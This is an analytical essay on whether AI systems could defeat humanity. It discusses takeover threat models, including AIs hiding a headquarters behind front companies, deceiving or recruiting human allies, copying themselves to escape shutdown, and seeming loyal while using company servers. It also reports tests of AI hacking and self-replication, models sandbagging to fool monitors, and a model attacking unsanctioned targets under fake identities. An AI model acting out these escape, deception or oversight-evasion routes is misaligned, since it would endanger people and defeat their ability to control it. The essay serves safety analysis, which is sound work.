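Most of these figures come from Kaufman, who runs the programs on his own computers. The online totals may also overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who keep winning get bored and leave, while people who keep losing stay, and that many play as fast as Leela even though they have time to think. The matches with Nakamura and the Jerusalem tournament, which had prize money, are better evidence.

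Leela still loses to a player with a large enough advantage in pieces. In the same discussion, someone who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess describes beating it in about forty minutes, after several losses, when it had no bishops or knights. Skill can make up for far more missing pieces than titotal's games suggested, but only up to a point. For the argument from quality, then, the size of humanity's advantage matters as much as that of the AI's lead in skill.

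### Where the chess analogy breaks down

In chess, both players see the whole board, know the rules and know that the game has started. None of this has to be true when an AI tries to defeat humanity. titotal thinks that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the smarter side. But the humans' advantage could be far larger than an extra queen. If people caught a hostile AI early, it might face all the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity, and even a very intelligent AI would find it hard to stop a missile already heading for its servers.

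A reader replied that catching the AI early is itself a contest of intelligence, since a hostile AI won't reveal itself when it is weakest. This is a good reply, and it fits Karnofsky's picture of AIs that behave well until they see an opening. But while an AI hides, it has to do its job and avoid obvious preparations, and it risks being replaced by a newer model.

Hidden information also makes luck matter. The best poker player loses many hands to worse players, and her skill shows only over a long evening. An attempt to defeat humanity might be more like a single hand. A superintelligence could choose plans that leave little to chance, but some things may be unpredictable for any mind. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of the weather, which AI probably can't forecast much further ahead than people can.

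Programs that play games like chess and Go have had enormous amounts of practice. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. It could do this because Go's rules are simple enough for a computer to simulate millions of games exactly. Nobody can simulate the world's governments, police forces and markets nearly as exactly, so an AI couldn't rehearse a takeover this way.

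Yudkowsky replies that a much smarter mind could learn from much less evidence. In theory, each yes-or-no answer can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty answers could pick out one possibility in a million. This requires finding twenty questions that each split the remaining possibilities evenly, and getting an answer to each.

Humans would lack practice too. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong player to come out ahead against Leela when it gave up its queen in return for a knight. The grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won it with a score of 20–14, but he had a losing record on his first day, and he credited his success partly to the many fast games he had played against a similar program. Humanity wouldn't be able to recover from early losses as he did. Yudkowsky emphasizes that people usually solve hard problems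 by failing repeatedly, but they can't learn from a failure that kills everyone.

### Gorillas and a stone-age genius

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell draws an analogy from history that he calls the "gorilla problem". Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but they now survive only if people let them. Russell asks whether humans could keep control of a world containing machines much more intelligent than they are.

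The example of humans and gorillas avoids the artificial rules of chess, and the physically weaker side won. But individual intelligence may not explain why. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years without posing much of a threat to gorillas. Farms, guns and logging came very late, and no one person invented them.

Grace's main objection is that what an individual can do depends heavily on knowledge shared by others. She imagines Alice, a genius in the stone age, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because millions of other people, living and dead, shared what they found out. By this reasoning, an AI as clever as one human would achieve almost nothing by itself, and doubling its intelligence would only about double that. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000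 people several years, and they didn't finish almost immediately once the mathematician John von Neumann joined. On this argument, we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat smarter than von Neumann to build better weapons than a whole country can.

She concedes, though, that AI systems might compete with humans even more easily than the comparison of individual minds suggests. Her best guess is that they would be better than people at learning from humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with each other. An AI today also starts with most of what people have written, which Alice never had. If a company can run millions of copies of it, the right comparison is with a society rather than a person.

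Yudkowsky and Soares have another way around the objection that one genius can't outdo a civilisation. As Lawfare notes in its review, the machine they fear is "smarter than humanity collectively". But their argument then depends more on the claim that such a machine will arrive while people are still poorly prepared. If weaker AIs come first and people spend a decade using them to secure computers and watch for trouble, the superintelligence will face a stronger opponent than today's humanity.

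Grace makes a similar point about tools. When an AI system becomes able to make pictures quickly, people can use similar software to do the same. So an advanced AI should be compared with a human who has all the other AI. One of her readers answers that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs working together should beat a person working with an AI. This is plausible where speed matters, as in hacking. Speed matters less for a decision that people make once and can spend a week on. Grace's argument also assumes that the other AI systems keep working for people, which contradicts the coordination assumption.

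### How much room is there above us?

The argument from quality works only if the skills that decide a conflict are like chess, where a player can be far better than any human. Some tasks don't leave that much room for improvement. No amount of intelligence helps anybody beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and no genius will make a fork twice as good as the ones we have. Grace suspects there is plenty of room above the human level in many important tasks, but she says this isn't obvious.

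A small advantage matters more in a contest than in other tasks. A slightly better fork is only slightly more useful, but a company that is slightly better than its competitors at everything can take most of their customers. The AI doesn't have to be better at everything, either. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes how Stockfish misjudges some positions that people understand, yet Stockfish still beats every human. An AI could similarly win despite gaps in its understanding, as long as its opponents couldn't steer the conflict towards those gaps.

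*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* predicts that AlphaZero would beat all the world's grandmasters even if they worked together and played only one move a day. This seems right, but a chess team chooses only one move at a time, so most of its members have nothing useful to add. In a real conflict, millions of defenders could each do something different at the same time.

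### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that discussions of superintelligence confuse ability with power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they define power as the ability to change one's environment. Humans gained most of their power from knowledge and tools, and with the same brains as our ancestors we can now alter the planet's climate. So an AI's abilities could grow a great deal without its power growing much, provided that people control what it can reach and do. They also expect few real tasks to be like chess, where machines far outperform people. For instance, they doubt that AI will predict political events much better than trained people with simple tools.

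Grace offers some evidence that intelligence isn't the main source of power among humans. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, but this doesn't give them authority over others. Elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than their voters. She also notes that elephants don't rule over gnats, despite being more intelligent. Power also depends on money, allies, trust and legal rights, and AIs may have none of these.

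An obvious objection is that people differ too little in intelligence for these figures to mean much, and that a superintelligence would be further from us than the smartest person is from the least intelligent. Grace answers that the human range is wide. The best and worst chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, which may be more than the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random.

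Her elephant example is less convincing, because elephants, unlike humans, can't invent insecticide. We have tried for more than a century to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. We are far more intelligent than they are and badly want to win, but we haven't succeeded because mosquitoes are numerous, live almost everywhere and breed quickly. Humans are also numerous and widespread, but we breed very slowly.

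Defenders of the argument from quality can accept that intelligence and power are different things. Bostrom's six superpowers are mostly ways of turning intelligence into power. A system without money can earn or steal some, and a system without a body can hire people to do physical work. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that each of these steps takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. A bank can refuse to open an account, for example, and a laboratory can ask who is placing an order. It is hard to say whether people would use these chances. Companies give AI systems access to money and machines because it is profitable, and they will see little reason to pay for safeguards against an AI that has worked reliably for years.

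### The nanotechnology example

Yudkowsky describes one route to victory, but only as a lower bound on what a superintelligent AI could do. The AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins from them, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins. The proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds tiny machines that copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment.

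Scientists have argued for decades about whether anybody could build such machines. The engineer Eric Drexler worked out designs for molecular factories in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley objected that a robot arm made of atoms would have fingers too fat to place single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers, and that the protein-building machinery in living cells shows that precise molecular assembly is possible. A 2006 review by the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such factories might be.

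Yudkowsky says that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and that this objection has become less common since the AI system AlphaFold 2. He is right that people underestimated what software could do. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had determined in laboratories over several decades, and there is no similar collection of working nanofactories for an AI to learn from.

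Algae are microscopic, live on sunlight and copy themselves, so machines that do the same are certainly possible, but algae have not killed everyone. The more a weapon resembles something in nature, the surer we can be that it is possible, but the less reason we have to think it could wipe out humanity. To build the machines Yudkowsky describes, the AI would need to design something far deadlier than evolution has produced, and get it right with few experiments.

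### Does the claim need a plan?

People often ask exactly how the AI would win, but defenders of the argument from quality tend to think this question misunderstands the claim. titotal reports that Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, sees no point in going into the details of a fight with a superior opponent. Anyone who could list the winning moves of the chess engine Stockfish in advance would be as good as Stockfish. People can also prepare for a plan once it is published, so the failure of every published plan would be little evidence that a better strategist's plans would fail.

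Critics reply that a claim without a mechanism can't be checked. If the nanotechnology example turns out not to work, defenders can say that it was only an illustration and that the AI would find something else. Since they wouldn't count that failure against their claim, they shouldn't treat a working example as strong support for it.

Defenders are right that we can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing how it will happen. But we trust the predictions that an ice cube will melt and that Stockfish will win because we have seen many ice cubes and games, and we know roughly when these predictions fail. An ice cube won't melt outdoors in a Siberian winter, and Stockfish can lose to an amateur if it starts without its queen. We have no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence to show us when a prediction about them would fail.

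Without a record of many games, people guess badly at how large an advantage makes up for a gap in skill. In chess, titotal's games suggested that an extra queen was plenty for a casual player. By late 2025, drawing on hundreds of thousands of games against people, the Leela Chess Zero project reported that a person needed to be close to international master strength to break even in fast games against Leela without its queen.

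Smaller contests could provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers could have AI systems try to break into guarded networks or win people over, and measure how large a human advantage each new model can overcome. That would test Bostrom's superpowers one at a time, though it couldn't show whether all six together would be enough to defeat humanity.

A stronger conclusion needs more evidence. Someone who claims only that a superintelligence would have a serious chance of winning can reasonably leave out how it would win, because they need only show that nobody has good grounds for ruling it out. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that it would win, which requires knowing that the AI's lead in skill would outweigh humanity's advantages, and nobody has measured either. Grace, assessing the whole case for existential risk from AI, thought the risk was a reasonable concern but couldn't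 see how anyone would come to find it overwhelmingly likely.

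## What would defeating humanity require in practice?

However an AI planned to win, it would need computers to run on, and it would have to deal with eight billion people. So we can list what defeating humanity would require without guessing the plan:

1. Surviving shutdown. People will try to switch the AI off once they realise what it is doing. It needs copies they can't reach, or some way to make them unwilling to try.
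2. Holding computing power and energy. A copy that survives on one stolen laptop has not been defeated, but it isn't going to defeat anybody either.
3. Getting physical work done, through people who help it (knowingly or not) or through machines it controls.
4. Overcoming resistance everywhere. Defeat in Karnofsky's sense covers all of us, so beating the strongest army isn't enough.
5. Keeping equipment running afterwards. Chips fail and storms bring down power lines, and at present people repair them.

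A long list of conditions is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because meeting one condition would probably make the others easier to meet. An AI that could stop governments from switching it off could probably also protect its power supply, and the money it made for one purpose would help with the others. If an AI had a 50% chance of meeting each of the five conditions independently, it would meet all five about 3% of the time. But if it had a 50% chance of surviving attempts to shut it down and, having survived, a 90% chance of meeting each of the other four conditions, it would meet all five about 33% of the time (0.5 × 0.9^4).

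### Killing many people, killing everyone and taking control

A disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million alive, roughly the population of Germany. One that killed 99.99% would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To kill everyone, an AI would have to reach people on remote islands, in submarines and at Antarctic research stations, who would by then know that something was killing the rest.

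Taking lasting control of humanity is a different task from killing everyone. Governments rule tens of millions of people with police forces that make up less than 1% of the population, because most people think resistance is hopeless or depend on the state for what they need. An AI that controlled food, money and communications might contain people similarly without killing many of them. But it would have to maintain control indefinitely, whereas an AI trying to kill everyone would have to succeed only once. It could force people to maintain its equipment, but it would then depend on workers who could sabotage that equipment.

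Defeating humanity might be fairly easy even if causing its extinction is nearly impossible. If a few thousand free people remained in hiding, the AI would not quite have defeated humanity by Karnofsky's definition, but those people could do nothing to stop it.

### Karnofsky's "AI headquarters"

In an appendix to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky accepts that hostile AIs would have a harder time if everybody realised what they were planning, because people could attack or switch off the few places that hold most of the servers. So the AIs would need an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment. The appendix, which Karnofsky admits is speculative, gives examples of how AIs might get a headquarters in two kinds of world.

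In the world he expects, companies have already put huge numbers of AIs to work, some on high-level business decisions and perhaps some controlling military drones. These AIs could recruit people by deceiving or threatening them, or by honestly promising to treat them better once AIs are in charge. Their human allies could then make money from the AIs' inventions and use it to rent servers and buy property. Because a person would officially own the property, the authorities might find it hard to detect the danger.

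The AIs could also exploit security holes in the servers they run on. They would appear to their owners to be working for the company while using its machines for themselves. If they operated enough weapons, they could defend a piece of territory openly, or make a deal with a government to protect it.

The AIs' headquarters would not have to stay secret forever. Karnofsky compares it to small countries that others hesitate to attack because they have allies and could do damage. People might know that the AIs there wanted independence and did some unethical things, and still disagree about how dangerous they were. Meanwhile the AIs could spread across several sites and arrange for factories to build robots that they could later take over. When the AIs at the headquarters finally attacked, AIs elsewhere would join in. People could switch those off, but would lose their own servers and robots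 in the middle of a war.

In the other scenario, people have deliberately kept human-level AI rare. Karnofsky thinks this is in many ways more dangerous, because a single AI that escaped would have little competition for server space as it multiplied. It could multiply with the help of a few human allies, and to outsiders the operation might look like an investment firm renting computers. This scenario also depends much less on the assumption that AIs would coordinate, because the attackers would all be copies of one system and would probably share the same goals.

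Karnofsky thinks the AIs could keep a huge population in a fairly small space, perhaps underground. His own figures make this doubtful. A million copies that each need 10^14 operations a second would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at full rated speed. At up to 700 watts each, the chips would draw 35 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. A front company could pass that off as an ordinary data centre. But the 300 million copies he starts with would need about 10 gigawatts, the output of ten large nuclear reactors, which is too much to hide in a bunker. Better chips would reduce these numbers, but for now the AIs would have to choose between a small secret headquarters and a large population running on other people's hardware.

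The appendix covers the end of the war more briefly. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs might build overwhelming numbers of weapons, disable everyone else's equipment by hacking it, or develop something like a biological weapon, but he doesn't work out any of these in detail. He also says little about upkeep, beyond suggesting that the AIs would build factories at their headquarters. The most advanced chips come from a handful of plants that rely on suppliers in many countries, and the AIs could not easily reproduce these plants and their supply chains on one site. But chips last for years, so the AIs would not need to do this immediately.

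### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025, three researchers at RAND, an American organisation that did much of the early work on nuclear strategy, looked more closely at how an AI might use nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill every human being. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes their work. They began as sceptics. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out, and they tried to disprove it. They counted only extinction, not the collapse of civilisation. They also set aside whether an AI would try to kill us, and asked only whether it could succeed.

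They don't think nuclear weapons would be enough to wipe out humanity. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions wouldn't reach everyone because people live in too many places. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population.

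They were more worried about disease. They concluded that a combination of designed pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, so the AI would need another way to reach them.

Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, since people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. The world makes more plastic than that each year, but the AI would have to get the gases made without international monitors finding out.

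An industry of that size would be hard to hide. If people discovered it and the AI could keep the factories running anyway, the AI would already have defeated them. Similarly, an AI that could launch the missiles of all nine nuclear states would already control much of their armed forces. Both routes are ways an AI might use great power, but they don't explain how it would get that power. Only the disease route looks like one a weaker AI might start with.

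Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI would be immensely difficult but is not an absurd idea. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that AI is currently unlikely to cause extinction on its own. This is somewhat reassuring about extinction but much less so about defeat, because the team did not count cases where an AI ruled over the survivors. People who accept the argument from quality will add that a superintelligence might find a fourth route.

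Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would have to meet four conditions to wipe out humanity, and that it would not succeed if it failed to meet any one of them. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would have to keep operating without human support, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had collapsed. It would also need to have set itself the objective of causing extinction.

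Vermeer calls all four requirements "capabilities", but the objective of causing extinction is a motive, and he had set motives aside at the start. He includes it because none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. That is reasonable for those scenarios, since only an AI that wanted everyone dead would search for the last survivors on islands. But an AI that only wanted to be in charge could stop much earlier. And the indifferent superintelligence that Bostrom describes, which covers the Earth with solar panels and computers, would kill everyone without having extinction as its objective.

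### Wouldn't people step in?

An AI would need time to meet all these conditions, and many critics think people would use that time to stop it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of this objection. The psychologist Steven Pinker has written that the way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, much as we need plants to supply oxygen, so it would have reason to keep us alive until machines could run the whole economy. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. He has since said that he sees an existential risk, mainly from people misusing AI.

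Swoboda and colleagues argue that the world would have to pass several checkpoints before a superintelligence could threaten humanity. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, fully automate the economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to shut it down. Because people could intervene at each checkpoint, Swoboda and colleagues conclude that humans can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

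The conclusion claims more than the premises support, because having an opportunity to stop an AI does not guarantee success. How much the checkpoints protect us depends on how likely people are to use each one well and how much the AI can interfere.

Swoboda and colleagues think a superintelligence could interfere a great deal with every checkpoint that comes after it is built. It could make money in financial markets instead of asking for resources, and hack into military systems instead of being given access. It could also copy itself to many places, or become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos. They have more hope for the decision whether to build it. But people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance, even though new models often have abilities their makers did not predict, and everyone would have to agree not to build it. When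 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company took part.

Their answer about the later checkpoints relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. Any AI that fits it would presumably be a superb hacker and trader, but that doesn't mean it could make chips, or keep a power station running after people had cut off the fuel. Their answer works less well for the human-level AIs in Karnofsky's main case, which would have to rely on their numbers and on people having given them access to everything.

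Karnofsky's own reply doesn't depend on superintelligence. He expects some warning signs, including scattered incidents in which AIs steal, lie or break into computers, but he doubts that people would stop using AI because of them. Such incidents have already happened. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He compares an AI takeover to civil wars and revolutions, which also come with warnings. People can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to act together and win.

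Romania in 1989 fits this description. Protests began in one city in mid-December, and on 21 December a crowd in the capital turned on the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu during a speech. He fled the next day and was executed on 25 December. He had about a week of warning and responded badly, but he fell largely because the army changed sides. The comparison is frightening if the AIs that guard our networks would join the attackers, as they would under the coordination assumption. Governments whose soldiers stay loyal usually put rebellions down, and we might do the same if our AIs stayed loyal.

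RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) also looks at what a government could do once an attack had begun. It reports on exercises about a global cyberattack by AI agents out of human control. The participants' priorities were fast analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed plan made before the crisis. The first two also have to be in place before an attack.

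*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, considers an AI that has already spread around the world. It examines three options for countering it, which are a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a huge area, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to hunt down the rogue system. The first two would also hurt people badly, so a government might hesitate to use them until it was sure how serious the threat was, and a hidden AI would try to keep it unsure.

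### Breaking into networks

Hacking would help an AI with several of the conditions, and researchers have measured it better than most other relevant skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gives them hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than that trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the test can no longer measure its limits.

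AISI also has models attack whole simulated company networks, which takes many steps in sequence. The first two, "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower", were small and had no active defences, and the model started with access to them. The newest, "Zero Energy", is much harder. AISI built it with security specialists, gave it strong protections and did not plant a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the results.

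| Simulated network | Model | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 attempts | AISI |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts | AISI |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | Help Net Security |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run, typically in 42.6 hours for $429 | Help Net Security |
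| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run, typically in 15.4 hours for $168 | Help Net Security |

Given only a goal, the two Astra models worked out their own methods and built their own tools. At $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 attacks. Karnofsky assumed in 2022 that reasonably competent attackers could find security holes in most companies' servers, and this part of his story now has a good deal of support.

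However, AISI's caveats are serious. Zero Energy had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system to respond when something looked wrong. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and one important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

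An AI trying to defeat humanity would face many such teams at once, and they would have AI too. AISI notes that defenders have already used recent models to make significant advances in finding security holes. Which side gains more depends partly on how quickly people install the fixes, and hospitals and water companies are often slow to do so.

### Copying itself

To survive shutdown, an AI would probably have to copy itself to computers its makers don't control. AISI tests parts of this with RepliBench, a set of tasks that includes buying computing power and passing the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of the tasks, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at getting money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI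 thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing.

AISI reasons that if a model can't do the separate tasks, it probably can't replicate on its own, which lets developers argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability. But a model that can do every task might still fail to put them together. So as models improve and pass these tests, the results no longer show whether a model is safe or dangerous.

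The tests also rely on models doing their best. AISI found that models can underperform when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. By the time of its report, it had not caught any model deliberately underperforming without being told to.

In October 2026 Anthropic tested whether models could spread by themselves across poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes, where there would be no central place to switch them off. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic warned that small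 models might manage it without help by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

Such an AI could survive shutdown and still have far too little computing power to defeat humanity. Anthropic expects the copies to spread slowly and to rely on insecure, widely available machines. A model small enough for those machines is much weaker than the ones that broke into Zero Energy, and a million weak copies on television boxes would be a lasting nuisance, perhaps a very expensive one. To threaten everybody, the copies would have to get into data centres and stay there while the owners tried to remove them. In 2025, AISI's tests found that models were weak at this, though no owner in the tests was trying to remove them.

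### Allies, armies and power stations

These tests provide little evidence about the other conditions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in one set of simulations, the model created fake identities while attacking targets it had no permission to attack. So a model can pretend to be a person, but keeping human allies for months is much harder, especially once the police are offering a reward. Researchers can measure how well an AI persuades a stranger in a conversation, which would show how it might recruit an ally but not whether the ally would stay.

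AI can already help people with physical work. Every leading model now beats human experts on AISI's questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, and in AISI's studies beginners managed difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help. These results matter for an attack using disease. But the beginners did the physical work themselves and could have stopped at any time, so the results don't show what an AI could do with robots and no human help.

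No experiment could test whether an AI can overcome resistance everywhere. War games might help a little, though their results depend on what their designers assume the AI can do. It would be easier to study whether an AI could maintain the infrastructure it runs on. Engineers could lock the staff out of a data centre and its power station, leave an AI in charge of whatever robots it can get, and measure how long both facilities keep running. At present, an AI that killed everyone would probably stop running soon afterwards, when something broke that only a person could fix. That might deter an AI, but only if it wanted to go on existing.

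## Do these arguments really leave motives out?

Most AIs that attacked humanity would need other AIs to join them, or at least to stay out of the way, and whether the others did so would depend on their motives. Karnofsky's main case is a war between all AIs and all humans. He doesn't say why any AI would fight, but he assumes something about their motives by putting them all on the same side.

The chance that an attempt to defeat humanity succeeds depends on which AIs take part. Suppose an attempt by all AIs would succeed 90% of the time, and an attempt by one company's AIs 1% of the time. If one attempt in ten involved all AIs and the rest involved one company's, the overall chance of success would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 10%. Someone who sets motives aside can estimate the 90% and the 1%, but not how often each kind of attempt would happen.

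### What Karnofsky's readers asked

In the comments under *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, one reader asked why every capable AI's goals would be compatible with other AIs' goals but not with ours. An AI whose goals conflict with ours would probably be in conflict with other AIs too. Someone replied that AIs with very different goals would all want resources, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Another reader objected that this argument is about a single agent and doesn't explain why different AIs would cooperate. If they all want the same resources, they might well fight over them.

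A better answer, which Karnofsky accepted, is that AIs with conflicting goals might still form a coalition against people because each expected to gain from it, as human groups sometimes do. He said the question was outside the scope of his essay, but that he would be "extremely nervous" if his main reason for expecting to survive were that AIs would fail to team up, even though each wanted to defeat us and together they could. He told another reader that it is unclear whether AIs will share many goals or coordinate more easily with each other than with humans. He thinks both are reasonably likely if developers build all of them in very similar ways.

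Karnofsky's reply assumes that each AI would like to defeat humanity, which many of his readers doubted. If the AIs are all enemies, it is sensible to be nervous about relying on quarrels between them. But one reader asked why people couldn't set "good" AIs against "bad" ones. The coordination assumption rules this out, because it implies that good AIs don't exist or don't fight for us.

Another reader asked how the AIs would come to trust each other. Companies will probably use AIs to watch their other AIs, and a conspiracy would have to recruit AIs with different owners. Karnofsky's essay suggests in a footnote that AIs could open email accounts and write to each other. The reader pointed out that a person could then pretend to be an AI and ask about the plans. More generally, a method that lets AIs check each other's intentions would probably also help human overseers find out which AIs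 they can trust.

Karnofsky replied that this assumes powerful techniques for keeping AIs loyal, and that experts don't agree we will have them. The reader answered that the two problems are linked however hard they are. This seems right, though the link may be weak. Copies of one model might trust each other just because they know they are copies, which wouldn't help anyone monitoring them.

Plotters also risk approaching an AI that reports them. If 1% of AIs would report a plot, and the plotters had to approach 500 of them at random, the chance that nobody reported it would be less than 1% (0.99^500). The plotters could improve these odds by choosing carefully whom to approach. People might also ignore the report, especially if AIs often raised false alarms.

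### How many AIs would have to be hostile?

Karnofsky writes that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. But AIs that stay loyal count on the human side. Let A be the number of AIs, H the number of humans, and s the share of AIs that are hostile, meaning that they would join an attempt. As an illustration, count every worker equally, and suppose that all the other AIs side with the humans. The hostile side then has the larger headcount if

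sA > H + (1 − s)A, or equivalently s > (A + H) ÷ 2A.

With 5 billion humans of working age and 10 billion AIs, more than 75% of the AIs would have to be hostile. With the 300 million copies that Karnofsky starts from, the formula gives 883%, so even all of them would be too few. Allowing for the copies' longer hours wouldn't change this. Even if every AI revolted, they would have the larger headcount only if there were more AIs than humans.

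Loyal AIs are useful only if people are willing to rely on them, though. Suppose people can't tell which AIs are loyal and switch off every AI they can reach, but the hostile ones have already escaped to machines of their own. The hostile AIs then face only the humans, and outnumber them if s > H ÷ A.

| Number of AIs, against 5 billion humans | Hostile share needed if the other AIs help humans | Hostile share needed if people switch the other AIs off |
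| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 million | Impossible | Impossible |
| 6 billion | 92% | 83% |
| 10 billion | 75% | 50% |
| 20 billion | 62.5% | 25% |
| 100 billion | 52.5% | 5% |

The more AIs there are, the more it matters whether we can tell which ones are loyal. When there are only slightly more AIs than people, it makes little difference whether the loyal AIs fight or sit idle. When there are 100 billion, people who can identify the loyal ones will, together with them, outnumber any hostile minority. If people can't identify them, a hostile twentieth of the AIs could outnumber humanity.

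The outcome of a real conflict depends on more than headcount. An AI that controls a power grid matters more than one that answers customers' emails, and most of the 5 billion people wouldn't fight. A small group can seize a government if everyone else waits to see who wins. So a hostile minority might win with far smaller numbers than these, and if the loyal AIs ran the data centres, even a hostile majority might lose.

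### One system, many copies, rival models

How much an argument from ability assumes about motives depends on who the attackers are. Bostrom's argument has to assume only that a single superintelligence makes the attempt and that no other AI is strong enough to stop it. According to *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether one AI system or several will end up with power, a single system will probably dominate if the first strategic, power-seeking AI gains power quickly compared with the time before the second appears. For example, a one-year lead is very long if the first AI can take over in a month, but it helps little if that AI needs ten years.

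A leading AI can't wait indefinitely. If it hides until it is sure of winning, people will keep building other AIs, and one of them might detect it or strike first. *The polarity problem* suggests that humanity is likely to be safer with several powerful systems than with one.

If the attackers are millions of copies of one model, they probably have much the same goals, but they could still disagree. In an outline of his case against a violent AI takeover, the researcher Matthew Barnett points out that developers adapt models after the initial training, so the AIs in use will differ. He also suggests that even identical copies may each have goals about itself. For example, two copies that each want to keep running could compete for the last free server.

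Copying also makes the hostile share likely to be close to either zero or 100%. A fault in training that made one copy hostile would probably make most of the others hostile too, and if one copy were reliably loyal, the rest would be too.

Having several rival companies makes it less likely that a very large share of AIs would be hostile. Suppose four companies each run a quarter of the 10 billion AIs, and each has a 20% chance of producing a hostile model. If three of the models were hostile, the hostile AIs would only equal the humans and loyal AIs in number, so all four models would have to be hostile for hostile AIs to outnumber everyone else. If the chances were independent, this would happen 0.16% of the time, compared with 20% if a single company ran all 10 billion AIs on one model. The four hostile models would also have to agree to work together.

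The chances wouldn't be independent, because companies copy each other's methods and train on much of the same data. A shared mistake could produce four hostile models at once. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a 2022 critique of Karnofsky's essay, adds that other developers might build models very similar to the first successful one, since copying a working design is cheaper than inventing a new one.

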